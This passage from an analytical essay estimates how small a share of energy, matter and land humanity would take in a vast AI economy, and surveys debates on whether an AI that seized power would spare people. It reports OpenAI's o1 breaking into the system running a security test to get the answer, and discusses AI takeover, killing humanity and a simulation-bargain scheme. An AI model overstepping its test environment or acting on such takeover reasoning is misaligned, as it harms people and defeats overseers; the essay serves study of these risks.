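### What a swarm would do to the Earth

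Even a petawatt of computing in low orbit could affect the climate. If solar panels turned a quarter of the sunlight they absorbed into electricity, the satellites would absorb 4 PW and radiate it all as heat. From 1,000 km up, the Earth fills about a quarter of the sky, so roughly 1 PW of that heat would reach it. That could warm the planet by up to 1.7°C, unless the satellites turned their radiators away from it.

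A swarm around the Sun raises the same problem on a larger scale. Dyson (1960) pointed out in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* that such a structure would radiate as much power as the star inside it, but as infrared instead of visible light. The effect on Earth depends on whether the collectors orbit inside or outside Earth's orbit.

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block all sunlight to the Earth. If the swarm used its power where it collected it, the Earth would still receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared, so the planet would be dark and plants would die.

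The builders could leave a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth. The gap would have to be about 860,000 km across for the whole Sun to be visible from the Earth, and collectors would have to turn edge-on as they passed through it. It would take up only about 14 millionths of the swarm's area, but would let through 30,000 times as much light as the Earth receives, because light from different parts of the Sun passes through the gap at different angles and most of it misses the Earth. Collectors farther out could catch much of the light that missed.

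With only a gap, though, the Earth would get far too hot, because it would receive an equal amount of infrared from the swarm on top of its normal sunlight. Doubling the heat it absorbed would warm it by more than 50°C, even without feedbacks such as extra water vapour. The builders would also need to aim their radiators away from the Earth, or put up a screen that let visible light through and reflected infrared.

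Collectors outside the Earth's orbit wouldn't block its sunlight, but would send some heat back inwards. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated the effect for a sphere of solar cells. A complete sphere would warm the Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

A larger sphere around the Sun would run cooler but need more material. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre at the Earth's distance, and a complete sphere there would have to radiate the same amount outwards. A black surface does so at 394 K (121°C), close to the 400 K that Peters assumes. At that temperature, the cells could turn at most 25% of the light into electricity. At 2.13 times the Earth's distance, the surface would cool to about 270 K, which suits solar cells much better, but the sphere would have 4.5 times the area and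 need correspondingly more material.

Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at this larger distance, covering 22% of the area. It would supply 4% of the Sun's power, or 1.56 × 10^25 watts, and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. It would take 1.3 × 10^23 kg of silicon, enough for a layer about 0.2 mm thick. Peters thinks the solar system has enough material, but Mercury alone could not supply it, because the silicon would weigh 40% as much as the planet, which is mostly metal.

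The estimate of 3°C may be too low. Peters told pv magazine that conservation of energy is enough to answer all the relevant questions, which suggests that the calculation leaves out climate feedbacks. If so, including them at the IPCC's central estimate would nearly triple the warming, to as much as 8°C. Peters says a swarm would require a way to control the Earth's temperature and calls a project on this scale "absurd and comical" today.

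The partial sphere leaves 96% of the Sun's power uncollected, but collecting all of it would allow fewer than five more doublings. An economy growing 15% a year would reach the partial sphere's limit only 21 years sooner than it would reach the Sun's whole output. To grow past that limit without overheating the Earth, it would have to control where its waste heat went or build around other stars.

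### Beyond the Sun

Energy from other stars would be useful mainly near those stars, since sending it back over several light years would be slow and wasteful. An economy could grow by sending machines to build new swarms there, but the speed of light limits how quickly they could arrive.

Nachtrieb and Smith model the economy as a sphere that uses all the starlight produced inside it. For its power to grow at rate *r*, its volume has to grow at the same rate, so its radius *X* has to grow at a third of that rate. The edge then moves at a speed of *rX* ÷ 3. Since it can't move faster than light (*c*), growth at rate *r* has to end when

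*X* = 3*c* ÷ *r*.

An economy growing at 3% a year reaches this limit at a radius of 100 light years, and one growing at 15% reaches it at 20. If the economy doubles every year, the limit is 4.3 light years, about the distance to the nearest star. In Nachtrieb and Smith's model, an economy growing at 15% a year would reach the limit only about 33 years after it had used up the Sun's output.

Growth would continue past that point, but more slowly. Even if its edge moved outward at the speed of light, a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light years would gain only 0.3% more power a year, and doubling would take about 260 years. Growth would slow further once the sphere reached the edges of the galaxy's thin disc, beyond which there are few stars.

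Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation with a complete swarm could send probes to other galaxies using little of its energy. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from whatever it finds on arrival. Launching two fusion-powered probes at 80% of the speed of light towards each of 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the swarm's output. The energy needed depends heavily on the mass of the machines, and would rise to 11,400 years of output if each weighed 500 tonnes, as in a cautious 1980 design. Nobody has built a machine of either size that can copy itself from raw rock.

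The accelerating expansion of space sets a final limit that more energy would not remove, and it has already put the most distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched now at 99% of the speed of light could eventually reach about 4 billion galaxies, or 2% of the bright galaxies in the observable universe.

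## How small the human fraction comes out

Ten billion people living decently would use 7% of the energy in a 100 TW economy, about 0.1% of what solar panels on all land could supply, and two parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output. These fractions cover only the energy people consume. Letting sunlight keep reaching the Earth would mean setting aside about 25,000 times as much energy as those people would use, and keeping the planet whole would mean setting aside half the mass of the four rocky planets.

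### Four levels against four economies

Each cell divides the power that ten billion people would use by the total available to the AI economy.

| Level | 100 TW | 6 PW (panels on all land) | 1% of the Sun's output | All of the Sun's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decent (7 TW) | 7% | 0.12% | 2 × 10^-12 | 2 × 10^-14 |
| World average (25 TW) | 25% | 0.4% | 7 × 10^-12 | 7 × 10^-14 |
| United States (90 TW) | 90% | 1.5% | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-13 |
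| Generous (1,000 TW) | Ten times the total | 17% | 3 × 10^-10 | 3 × 10^-12 |

Take the generous level, which comes to 1 PW, or 10^15 watts. In the 6 PW economy, the fraction is

10^15 ÷ (6 × 10^15) = 0.17, or about a sixth.

If the economy captures the Sun's whole output, it is

10^15 ÷ (3.8 × 10^26) = 2.6 × 10^-12, or about one part in 380 billion.

The human fraction depends far more on the size of the AI economy than on people's standard of living. Raising the standard of living from the decent level to the generous one multiplies the fraction by about 140, while expanding the economy's energy supply from solar panels on all land to the Sun's whole output divides it by about 63 billion.

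At the decent level, people would use less than 1% of the economy's energy once the economy exceeds 700 TW, about five doublings from today. At the generous level, the threshold is 100 PW, more than half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so in practice the economy would need collectors in space. Making all food with electricity would add 21 TW to the decent level, but the total would still be only 0.5% of 6 PW.

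In an economy confined to the Earth, the human fraction is much larger when counted by land than by energy consumed. Suppose people keep 39 million km² of wild nature, 10 million km² of gardens, 7 million km² of efficient farms without animals, and 1.4 million km² of towns. If the economy would otherwise cover that land with panels producing 40 watts per square metre, it gives up about 2.3 PW, or 38% of the total. The same people living at the decent level would consume 0.12% of the total. So while the economy stays on Earth, people's small share of energy consumption is a poor guide to how much they and machines would compete for space.

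### Bodies, consumption and sunlight

Claims about how little people need often refer to different quantities: the energy that human bodies run on, the energy that supplies everything people consume, or the sunlight that keeps the Earth habitable. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the Sun's output to the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault. The last column applies his comparison to the other quantities to show how far apart they are.

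| What people get | Power | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy for eight billion bodies | 0.8 TW | 2 × 10^-15 | 0.04 cents |
| Decent consumption | 7 TW | 2 × 10^-14 | 0.3 cents |
| US consumption | 90 TW | 2 × 10^-13 | 4 cents |
| Generous consumption | 1,000 TW | 3 × 10^-12 | 45 cents |
| Sunlight for the Earth | 170,000 TW | 4.5 × 10^-10 | $77 |

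Yudkowsky uses the first and last rows. The $77 is the price of the Earth's sunlight. He uses the 800 GW (100 watts for each of eight billion people) to argue that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so even in a small solar system. But keeping them alive would take more than 800 GW, because people need food, which takes more energy to make than it contains. Feeding eight billion people the factory-made diet described earlier would take about 17 TW.

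The $77 is also a minimum, because a gap left for Earth in a swarm at Mercury's distance would let through about 30,000 times as much light as Earth receives. If collectors farther out caught none of the rest, the equivalent sum from Arnault's fortune would be over $2 million, still a tiny part of the total.

Most other claims are about consumption, including the figure of one part in four trillion for ten billion people living like Americans. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes another, a compromise proposed by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in which digital minds get the vast majority of society's resources and people get some of them. The summary gives no figure for the human share, but the table suggests that a tiny share could still support great affluence.

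In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of AIs' resources, and that keeping people only as uploads (software copies of their brains) might take a trillionth. These fractions measure something different from those in the table. Greenblatt divides by everything the AIs could ever reach, including other galaxies, and most of what they would lose comes from delaying their expansion, so the resemblance to 4.5 × 10^-10 is a coincidence.

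### The same comparison for matter

The differences are even larger for matter. The table's assumed figures are 38 tonnes of buildings and goods per person for a decent life and 181 tonnes for the average in rich regions.

| What ten billion people keep | Mass | Share of the four rocky planets | Share of all eight planets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decent buildings and goods | 3.8 × 10^14 kg | 3 × 10^-11 | 1 × 10^-13 |
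| Rich-country buildings and goods | 1.8 × 10^15 kg | 2 × 10^-10 | 7 × 10^-13 |
| The whole Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 kg | 51% | 0.2% |

The Earth weighs about three billion times as much as everything ten billion people would own at the rich-country level. People never touch most of that mass, but its gravity holds the air and oceans in place. If the AI economy had a use for every tonne of rock, keeping the Earth would mean giving up a large share of the rocky planets' mass, equivalent to $86 billion of Arnault's $170 billion. As a share of all the planets' mass, the equivalent falls to about $380 million. For building material the figure lies in between, because Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium.

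An economy that needed only energy would have little reason to take the Earth apart, since Mercury alone could supply the material for a complete swarm of solar collectors. If it also needed the Earth's matter, the energy required to take the planet apart wouldn't prevent it, because the Sun emits that much in about a week.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) counts people's survival as the loss of one whole planet for the AI. If the AI has only one solar system, that is a far larger loss than the Earth's sunlight, but both are negligible if it can reach billions of galaxies.

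### Why an AI might not pay $77

Yudkowsky wrote his essay to rebut the claim that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He attributes this claim to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Similarly, an AI that blocked all the Sun's light would have slightly more energy for its own aims than one that left a gap for the Earth. If it had no interest in anything living there, it would have no reason to accept even that tiny loss.

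Arnault spends money on things he wants, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that Arnault has never done any good. But $170 billion would pay for only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and the money has far more possible uses than that, so even someone who gave it away at random would be unlikely to choose any particular use.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and the Earth's living things for energy. He recalls, but had not rechecked, that burning the life on a square metre of the Earth's surface yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on it. That gain would be trivial for an economy with a whole star, but still worth collecting if doing so took less energy than it yielded.

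Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy their sunlight through trade. In his example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, yet trade cuts Freedonia's work from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. This law of comparative advantage shows that a more productive country can gain by trading with a less productive one, but not that trading is better than conquest. If Freedonia could save two hours (an invented figure) by taking Sylvania's land, the one hour it saves by trading would give it no reason to hold back. People would be in Sylvania's position if an AI could produce more with their sunlight than they could.

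The argument also requires at least one superintelligence that wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects companies to build one because they train AIs to persist at hard problems. He cites a security test in which the target program failed to start. OpenAI's o1 model found a way into the system running the test and started a new copy of the program with a command that revealed the answer. This is only weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy, because o1 was persisting at a task it had been given. His stronger reason is that if a company built an AI that was content with a small solar panel, that company or a competitor would go on to build a more ambitious one.

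### Whether slight concern would be enough

The main reply is that if people need so few resources, an AI would have to care about them only very slightly to spare them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued this in a comment on Soares's post, guessing that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that human societies would spend far more than that on aims such as protecting nature and respecting gods that most of their members don't believe in. Even a faint preference for or against people would therefore outweigh the resources gained by killing them.

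A simple model shows what divides the two sides. Suppose an AI values each share of the total resources equally, and getting all of them is worth 1. It also places a value *v* on people's survival, which costs a fraction *f* of the resources. It gets 1 if it takes everything and 1 − *f* + *v* if it spares people, so it spares them if

*v* > *f*.

The tables' estimates of *f* show that in an economy using the Sun's whole output, a very small *v* would be enough, but that *f* is never zero. So if *v* is zero, a larger solar system doesn't help. Both sides accept this. Greenblatt thinks that AIs with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI that cared could easily spare the resources to keep them alive. They disagree about how likely *v* is to be large enough, which can't be calculated from watts or tonnes.

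In the model, an AI that cares slightly about people won't necessarily give them a small share. An AI with a *v* of 10^-9 would let the Earth keep its sunlight, but one with a *v* of 10^-10 would take all of it rather than leave a quarter. It might still keep people somewhere that needs fewer resources, since even the generous level of consumption takes a share of only 3 × 10^-12. Greenblatt similarly warns that an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter.

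Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs which had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to protect people. It could fail if the AIs were impatient, competed with one another, or never acted on it. This gives a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that slight concern exists and is enough. Including deaths during the takeover itself, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die. These are personal guesses from what Greenblatt calls "pretty low-effort notes".

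*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might lead AIs to care about humanity about as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care about humanity even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

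Matolcsi proposes a way to give an AI a reason to spare people even if it doesn't care about them. If people somewhere build a safe superintelligence, their descendants could run many simulations of societies like ours and give ten real planets to each simulated AI that took power but left its people alone on Earth. A real AI that had just taken power couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. It would lose one planet by sparing people if its world was real and gain ten if it was simulated, so it should spare them if it thinks the chance of being simulated is above one in eleven. Soares objects, in remarks Matolcsi quotes, that people's chances of success may be far too small for the bargain to work, and that the survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else. The scheme also depends on AIs finding this kind of reasoning persuasive, which nobody can test yet.

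Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an AI's slight concern for humans would have to be the right kind of concern. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI might preserve people but edit them to suit its other preferences, much as people who love nature might still remove its most painful parasites. Or it might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. They don't rule out survival, but in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. Their examples show that concern can go wrong in many ways, but they don't establish how often it would.

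Even an AI with well-meant concern for people might only keep them alive. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills, gains 1,000 points from using a star for its own purposes, and gains 10 from giving the star to people. To avoid killing eight billion people, it would give up as many as eight million stars. But it would never give the survivors a star of their own, or anything else beyond what they needed to stay alive. It would not pay for the step from a decent life to a generous one, even though that step costs less than 45 cents on Arnault's scale.

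## When a small share of energy is not a small cost

People could be priced out of land even if they need very little of it, because solar panels can earn much more per hectare than crops. Sparing the Earth could also slow an AI economy's growth, which would be a large loss to an impatient owner but almost none to a patient one. And if people's wants grow as fast as the economy, their share of its energy won't shrink. That would raise the human share by up to 13 powers of ten, more than any other change to the assumptions.

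### What a hectare can earn

The opportunity cost of growing food on land is the value of the land's best alternative use, which in a sunny place may be solar power. A hectare (10,000 m²) of panels averaging 20 watts per square metre, nearly twice the average for today's solar farms, would produce about 1,750 MWh a year.

US solar power contracts averaged $61.40 per MWh in the second quarter of 2026 (TaiyangNews, *Europe Solar PPA Prices Rise In Q2 2026 As US Market Softens*). Berkeley Lab (2025) put the cost of US solar power in 2024 at $60 per MWh without tax credits. The world average for new solar farms is $44 per MWh (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, 2026). The rent in the last row is from Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026).

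| | Per MWh | Per hectare a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income from electricity | $61.40 | $107,500 |
| Left after US costs | $1.40 | $2,450 |
| Left after world average costs | $17.40 | $30,450 |
| Average US cropland rent | | $395 |

Even at US costs, the panels earn six times the farm rent. But a 2% rise in costs would wipe out that advantage, and the prices and costs come from different years. Actual leases are better evidence. In AgriNews' *Farm managers surveyed on renewable energy agreements* (2026), nearly all the Illinois managers who reported rents for new solar or wind projects gave figures between $1,000 and $2,999 an acre. Illinois cropland rents for $261 an acre, so energy companies pay roughly 4 to 11 times as much as farmers.

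These high bids have barely affected farming as a whole, because developers want only a small part of the land. The average US cropland rent fell by $1 an acre in 2026. An AI economy could need much more land. At 20 watts per square metre, solar panels on all the land that is neither farmed nor forested could supply about 820 TW. Energy use would pass that level after a little over five doublings from today, and new panels would then have to displace farms or forests.

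Suppose that by then electricity still sold for $61.40 per MWh but automation had cut the cost of producing it to $10 (an invented figure). A hectare of panels would earn about $90,000 a year, and anyone who wanted to grow food on that land would have to match that.

| Who sets the rent | Per hectare | Food without animal products (1,200 m²) | Diet with beef and milk (5,000 m²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
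| US farmers | $395 | $47 | $198 |
| Illinois energy developers, at $1,500 an acre | $3,700 | $445 | $1,850 |
| An AI economy short of land | $90,000 | $10,800 | $45,000 |

The food in the third column is grown on 1,200 m² and supplies one body with about 100 watts. Solar panels on the same land would supply 24 kW, enough to run 24 robots at 1 kW each. To keep the land for food, that person would have to outbid anyone who wanted it to power all 24 robots.

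The best reply is that people could instead eat food made in factories and indoor farms. Making one person's food this way takes about 2.1 kW, which needs only 105 m² of these panels. The electricity would cost about $1,130 a year, so a person's food for a year could not cost much more than that plus the cost of the factories.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that AI workers could eventually raise land prices and lower wages until human workers couldn't buy enough food. A 1 kW robot uses about $540 of electricity a year. If competition drove a person's annual pay down to that level, it would cover less than half of the electricity needed to make their food in a factory. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, but points out that people could still live well on dividends, government payments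 or charity.

### How far rents could rise

Natural resources earn less than 5% of the world's income today, and the share is not noticeably rising, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). Whether that share rises under full automation depends on how easily machines can replace land. The table shows a simple economy in which land starts with 5% of income. The number of machines and workers then grows a thousandfold, while land and technology stay the same. Economists measure ease of replacement by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the second column and 0.5 in the third.

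| After thousandfold growth | Land fairly easy to replace | Land hard to replace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | × 708 | × 20 |
| Land's share of income | 5% | 98% |
| Rent per hectare | × 708 | × 385 |
| Pay of a worker whom machines can fully replace | −29% | −99.96% |

Rent rises steeply in both cases. Even if land's share of income stays at 5%, an economy 708 times as large on the same number of hectares means the average rent per hectare is 708 times as high. People whose incomes grow with the economy can pay this as easily as they pay today's rent, but people who depend on wages can't.

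Trammell and Korinek consider the third column unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because people still use little energy compared with the sunlight that reaches Earth. They focus on the middle case. Better technology could offset the fall in pay, but in their model with fixed land, wages stagnate even if technology raises the productivity of workers and machines at the same rate.

The Industrial Revolution offers some reassurance. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay, describes work by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson showing that British land rents stayed nearly flat after 1750, although population, wages and capital all grew quickly. The essay attributes this to coal and steam power replacing things that people had previously needed land to produce, such as firewood and fodder. But unlike coal, which came from underground, solar panels take up land. For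 an AI economy, the equivalent of coal would be fusion, which needs little land but adds heat, or solar power in space.

Cheap automated goods don't necessarily raise rents either. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that in a simple economy, rent rises only if people spend less in total on automated goods, leaving more money to compete for land. Suppose people spend 40 of their 100 units of income, not counting rent, on automated goods, and that land rent equals the remaining 60. Then the price of automated goods halves:

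- If people buy 1.5 times as many, they spend 30, and rent rises to 70.
- If they buy three times as many, they spend 60, and rent falls to 40.

In this model, people compete for land only with one another. If an AI economy also needed land for solar panels, it would add to demand, so the model may underestimate how far rents would rise.

Song also shows how much land ownership matters. In one version of the model, the share of land a group uses is the average of its share of land ownership and its share of all other purchasing power. If people had only 1% of the other purchasing power but owned half the land, they would use about 25% of all land and could live on the rent from the rest of their land. If they owned no land, they would use 0.5%.

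Buying land before rents rise would protect people fairly cheaply. At the average cropland price of $6,020 an acre in USDA's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026), 1,200 m² costs about $1,800, though the price would climb if everyone bought at once. Governments could instead tax land and energy and share out the proceeds. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers such taxes promising because AI needs both resources and governments can measure them easily. It warns that the taxes may not be enough to reduce inequality, and that it can be hard to separate the value of land from the value of what people have built on it.

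### What delay costs

Sparing the Earth could delay an AI economy's growth as well as limit its resources. If it stayed at 590 TW on Earth to keep warming from waste heat to one degree, instead of growing to 6 PW before moving into space, it would start building there from a base a tenth as large. It would then need a little over three doublings to catch up.

If the economy doubled every year, it would be about three years behind, and so an eighth of the size it could have been throughout its growth. But growth ends when the economy uses all of the Sun's output. The delayed economy reaches that point three years late and is then as large as it would have been, so its total loss is three years of full output. If the Sun shines for another 5 billion years, that is 3 ÷ 5,000,000,000, or 6 × 10^-10, of everything the economy will ever produce.

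This calculation values output in the distant future as much as output now. Whoever controls the economy may prefer to have things sooner. If they discount the future at a steady rate, then

share of value lost = 1 − e^(−discount rate × delay).

| Discount rate | One month's delay | Three years' delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 × 10^-11 | 6 × 10^-10 |
| 0.1% a year | 0.008% | 0.3% |
| 1% a year | 0.08% | 3% |
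| 5% a year | 0.4% | 14% |
| 69% a year | 6% | 88% |

At the last rate, each year of delay halves something's value, so a three-year delay destroys seven-eighths of it. Going from no discounting to 0.1% a year makes the biggest difference, because someone who cares even slightly less about next year than this year gives almost no weight to most of the Sun's remaining life.

In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That seems more plausible than three years, because factories in space could keep multiplying while growth on Earth was limited. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power, since much of what they valued might be lost before they finished, and that they would be more willing to make deals with people.

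Soares makes the opposite case in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that the energy from burning the Earth's living things would speed up an AI's work, so it could reach more galaxies before they moved out of range. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that the AI would start on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers.

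A delay would put only a tiny fraction of galaxies out of reach. Probes could reach roughly 16 billion light years at most, and that distance shrinks by about one light year a year. A three-year delay therefore loses about 6 × 10^-10 of the reachable volume, or around two of the 4 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg considered reachable. An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible and had no use for people would still refuse to give up those two.

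Competition could make even a patient AI hurry. Suppose two AI economies of equal size double every year, and each permanently keeps whatever share of the solar system it holds when growth ends. If one of them pauses for a month to protect the Earth, its final share falls from 50% to 48.6%. If it pauses for three years, its share falls to 11%. If both doubled every 16 days instead, a one-month pause would leave the one that paused with about 21%. But if both agreed to pause and each could check that the other was doing so, neither would lose any share.

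### Wants that grow with the economy

The tiny human fractions apply if people's energy use stops rising while the economy keeps growing. Suppose instead that people's energy use grows by *e*% for every 1% the economy grows. The next table shows the result as total energy use grows from today's 21 TW, all of which we count as human use, to the Sun's whole output.

| *e* | Human share at the end | Power per person |
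| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 × 10^-14 | 2.1 kW |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10^-7 | 9 GW |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.8 PW |
| 1 | 100% | 38 PW |

If *e* is 1, people use everything, however large the economy becomes. Even at 0.5, each person uses as much power as several large power stations.

The plateau in rich countries' energy use since 1970 suggests that *e* is well below 1 for homes, food and travel. And *e* can't stay high for people who own little, because someone with a millionth of the world's income can't keep buying more than a millionth of its energy. So the share could stay large only if people kept a large part of the economy and still had a use for it.

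Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) lists wants that might never level off, including longer lives, research into new products, and philanthropy. For example, a utilitarian who thought that each happy artificial mind added the same amount of good might keep paying for more of them after meeting every personal want. A few very rich people with this view could be enough to keep the human share high, if what they paid for counts as human use.

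### Goods that stay scarce

Some things don't become more plentiful however many robots there are. Forethought's examples are natural beaches, historical artefacts and concerts by human musicians. By one common measure, the world has about 356,000 km of coastline, or less than 4 cm for each of ten billion people.

The essay shows with a simple formula how such goods could come to dominate spending. A person's satisfaction is

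10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human service. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction in total, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. If *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to the buyer, spending changes like this:

| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human service |
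| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

People in the last row spend nearly all their income on one another's services, although machines make nearly everything they own. Services such as concerts take little energy, so people could account for a large share of the economy's spending but a tiny share of its energy use. Their share of energy use is therefore weak evidence of their share of income.

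Forethought doubts that human service will dominate in this way. Companies keep inventing new goods, so people don't just get more of the same things. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of US soda sales in 1940 but has less than a fifth now, because rivals offered new drinks. Human service also takes up the customer's time. Going to a concert means missing whatever entertainment machines can offer that evening, so people might turn down even a free ticket.

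Status is scarce too, because not everyone can be at the top. How competition for status affects energy use depends on what people compete over. Competition for original paintings raises their price but hardly changes energy use. If people compete to own the largest yacht or the most computers, whenever one person gets ahead, others have a reason to catch up, and energy use could rise with income indefinitely. Forethought expects the rich to compete increasingly over who owns the most productive assets, which would make the AI economy grow faster without increasing what people consume.

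### What counts as human use

A consistent rule is to count whatever the AI economy could use for other purposes if there were no people. This includes computing that someone asks for and benefits from, such as designing a medicine, but not computing that helps one factory supply another that makes nothing for people. Sunlight that keeps the Earth habitable also counts. Wildlife that people protect for its own sake belongs in a separate total.

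The next table starts with decent consumption for ten billion people and adds one item at a time. The computing allowance is one megawatt per person, or 50,000 brain equivalents.

| Added item | Total so far | Share of the Sun's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decent consumption | 7 × 10^12 W | 2 × 10^-14 |
| A megawatt of computing each | 1 × 10^16 W | 3 × 10^-11 |
| Sunlight for the Earth | 1.8 × 10^17 W | 5 × 10^-10 |
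| Light that passes through a gap in the swarm but misses the Earth | 5 × 10^21 W | 1 × 10^-5 |
| Protection, at 0.1% of the economy | 4 × 10^23 W | 1 × 10^-3 |

The fourth item can be left out if collectors farther from the Sun catch the light that misses the Earth. Keeping the gap in place would also take some work, because collectors inside the Earth's orbit circle the Sun faster than the Earth does. At Mercury's distance, each would overtake the Earth about every 116 days, so different collectors would continually have to turn aside as they passed.

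Protection is the largest item, and its size depends on the threat. Guarding against ordinary crime might take a few robots per person, which would use several kilowatts. Forethought calls guarding against another AI economy a contest, meaning that the outcome depends on how many resources each side uses relative to the other. Suppose an attacker could use 1% of the whole economy's energy, and defence takes a tenth as much energy as attack. Protection then takes 0.1% of the economy's energy, whatever the economy's size. If the economy used the Sun's entire output, that would be about 4 billion times as much power as ten billion people would use living like Americans.

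People might not need a separate defence. If the AI economy's members already enforced laws to protect one another's property, those laws could cover people with few extra resources, and only those extra resources would count as human use. So whether protection adds a trillionth or a thousandth depends more on politics than on physics.

### If the AI economy never leaves the Earth

Building in space might stay too expensive, governments might ban it, or owners might not want that much growth. Total power would then be at most around 6 PW from panels on all land, or about 20 PW if floating panels also covered the oceans.

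If people kept the land they want for farms, towns, gardens and wild nature, the AI economy would lose about 38% of the 6 PW, even if they lived modestly and consumed hardly any of that power. If people kept only the farms and towns, it would lose about 6%. An AI that cared only slightly about people might spare them a billionth of its resources, but not 6% or 38%.

If nuclear power supplied the economy, people would also compete with machines for the right to release heat. If warming from this heat were limited to one degree, ten billion people living like Americans would use at least 15% of the allowance. Without energy from space to hold down prices, land rents could stay high permanently.

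The best reply is that an economy confined to the Earth might also stop growing well before it filled the land. At 100 TW, for example, it could fit all its solar panels on 5 million km², about an eighth of the land that is neither farmed nor forested. People would then use a large share of its energy but could keep nearly all their farms and forests.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table ranks the assumptions by how much changing each one could shift the result. The result is the human fraction of energy in the first three rows, the share of value lost through delay in the fourth, and the rent on land in the last.

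| Assumption | If it holds | If it fails | Powers of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's wants level off | Use stays at 21 TW | Use grows as fast as the economy | 13 |
| The economy expands into space | It uses the Sun's whole output | It stops at 6 PW | 11 |
| Only consumption counts | Decent lives take 7 TW | Protection takes 0.1% of the total | 11 |
| Owners are patient | Three years' delay costs 6 × 10^-10 | It costs seven-eighths | 9 |
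| Land stays cheap | Rent stays at today's level | Rent rises 700-fold | 3 |

These effects interact, so they can't just be added together. For instance, if people's energy use grows as fast as the economy, the human fraction is the same whether the economy stops at 6 PW or uses the whole Sun. The most extreme cases are not the most likely. Energy use growing exactly as fast as the economy would go against fifty years of evidence from most rich countries, while a discount rate of a few per cent a year is ordinary among investors today.

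A larger shift also doesn't always mean more harm to people. If the human fraction rose from 10^-13 to 10^-6 because everyone had become vastly richer, people would be better off. A tenfold rise in rent is only one power of ten, but someone who owned no land and had no income besides wages could lose their home.
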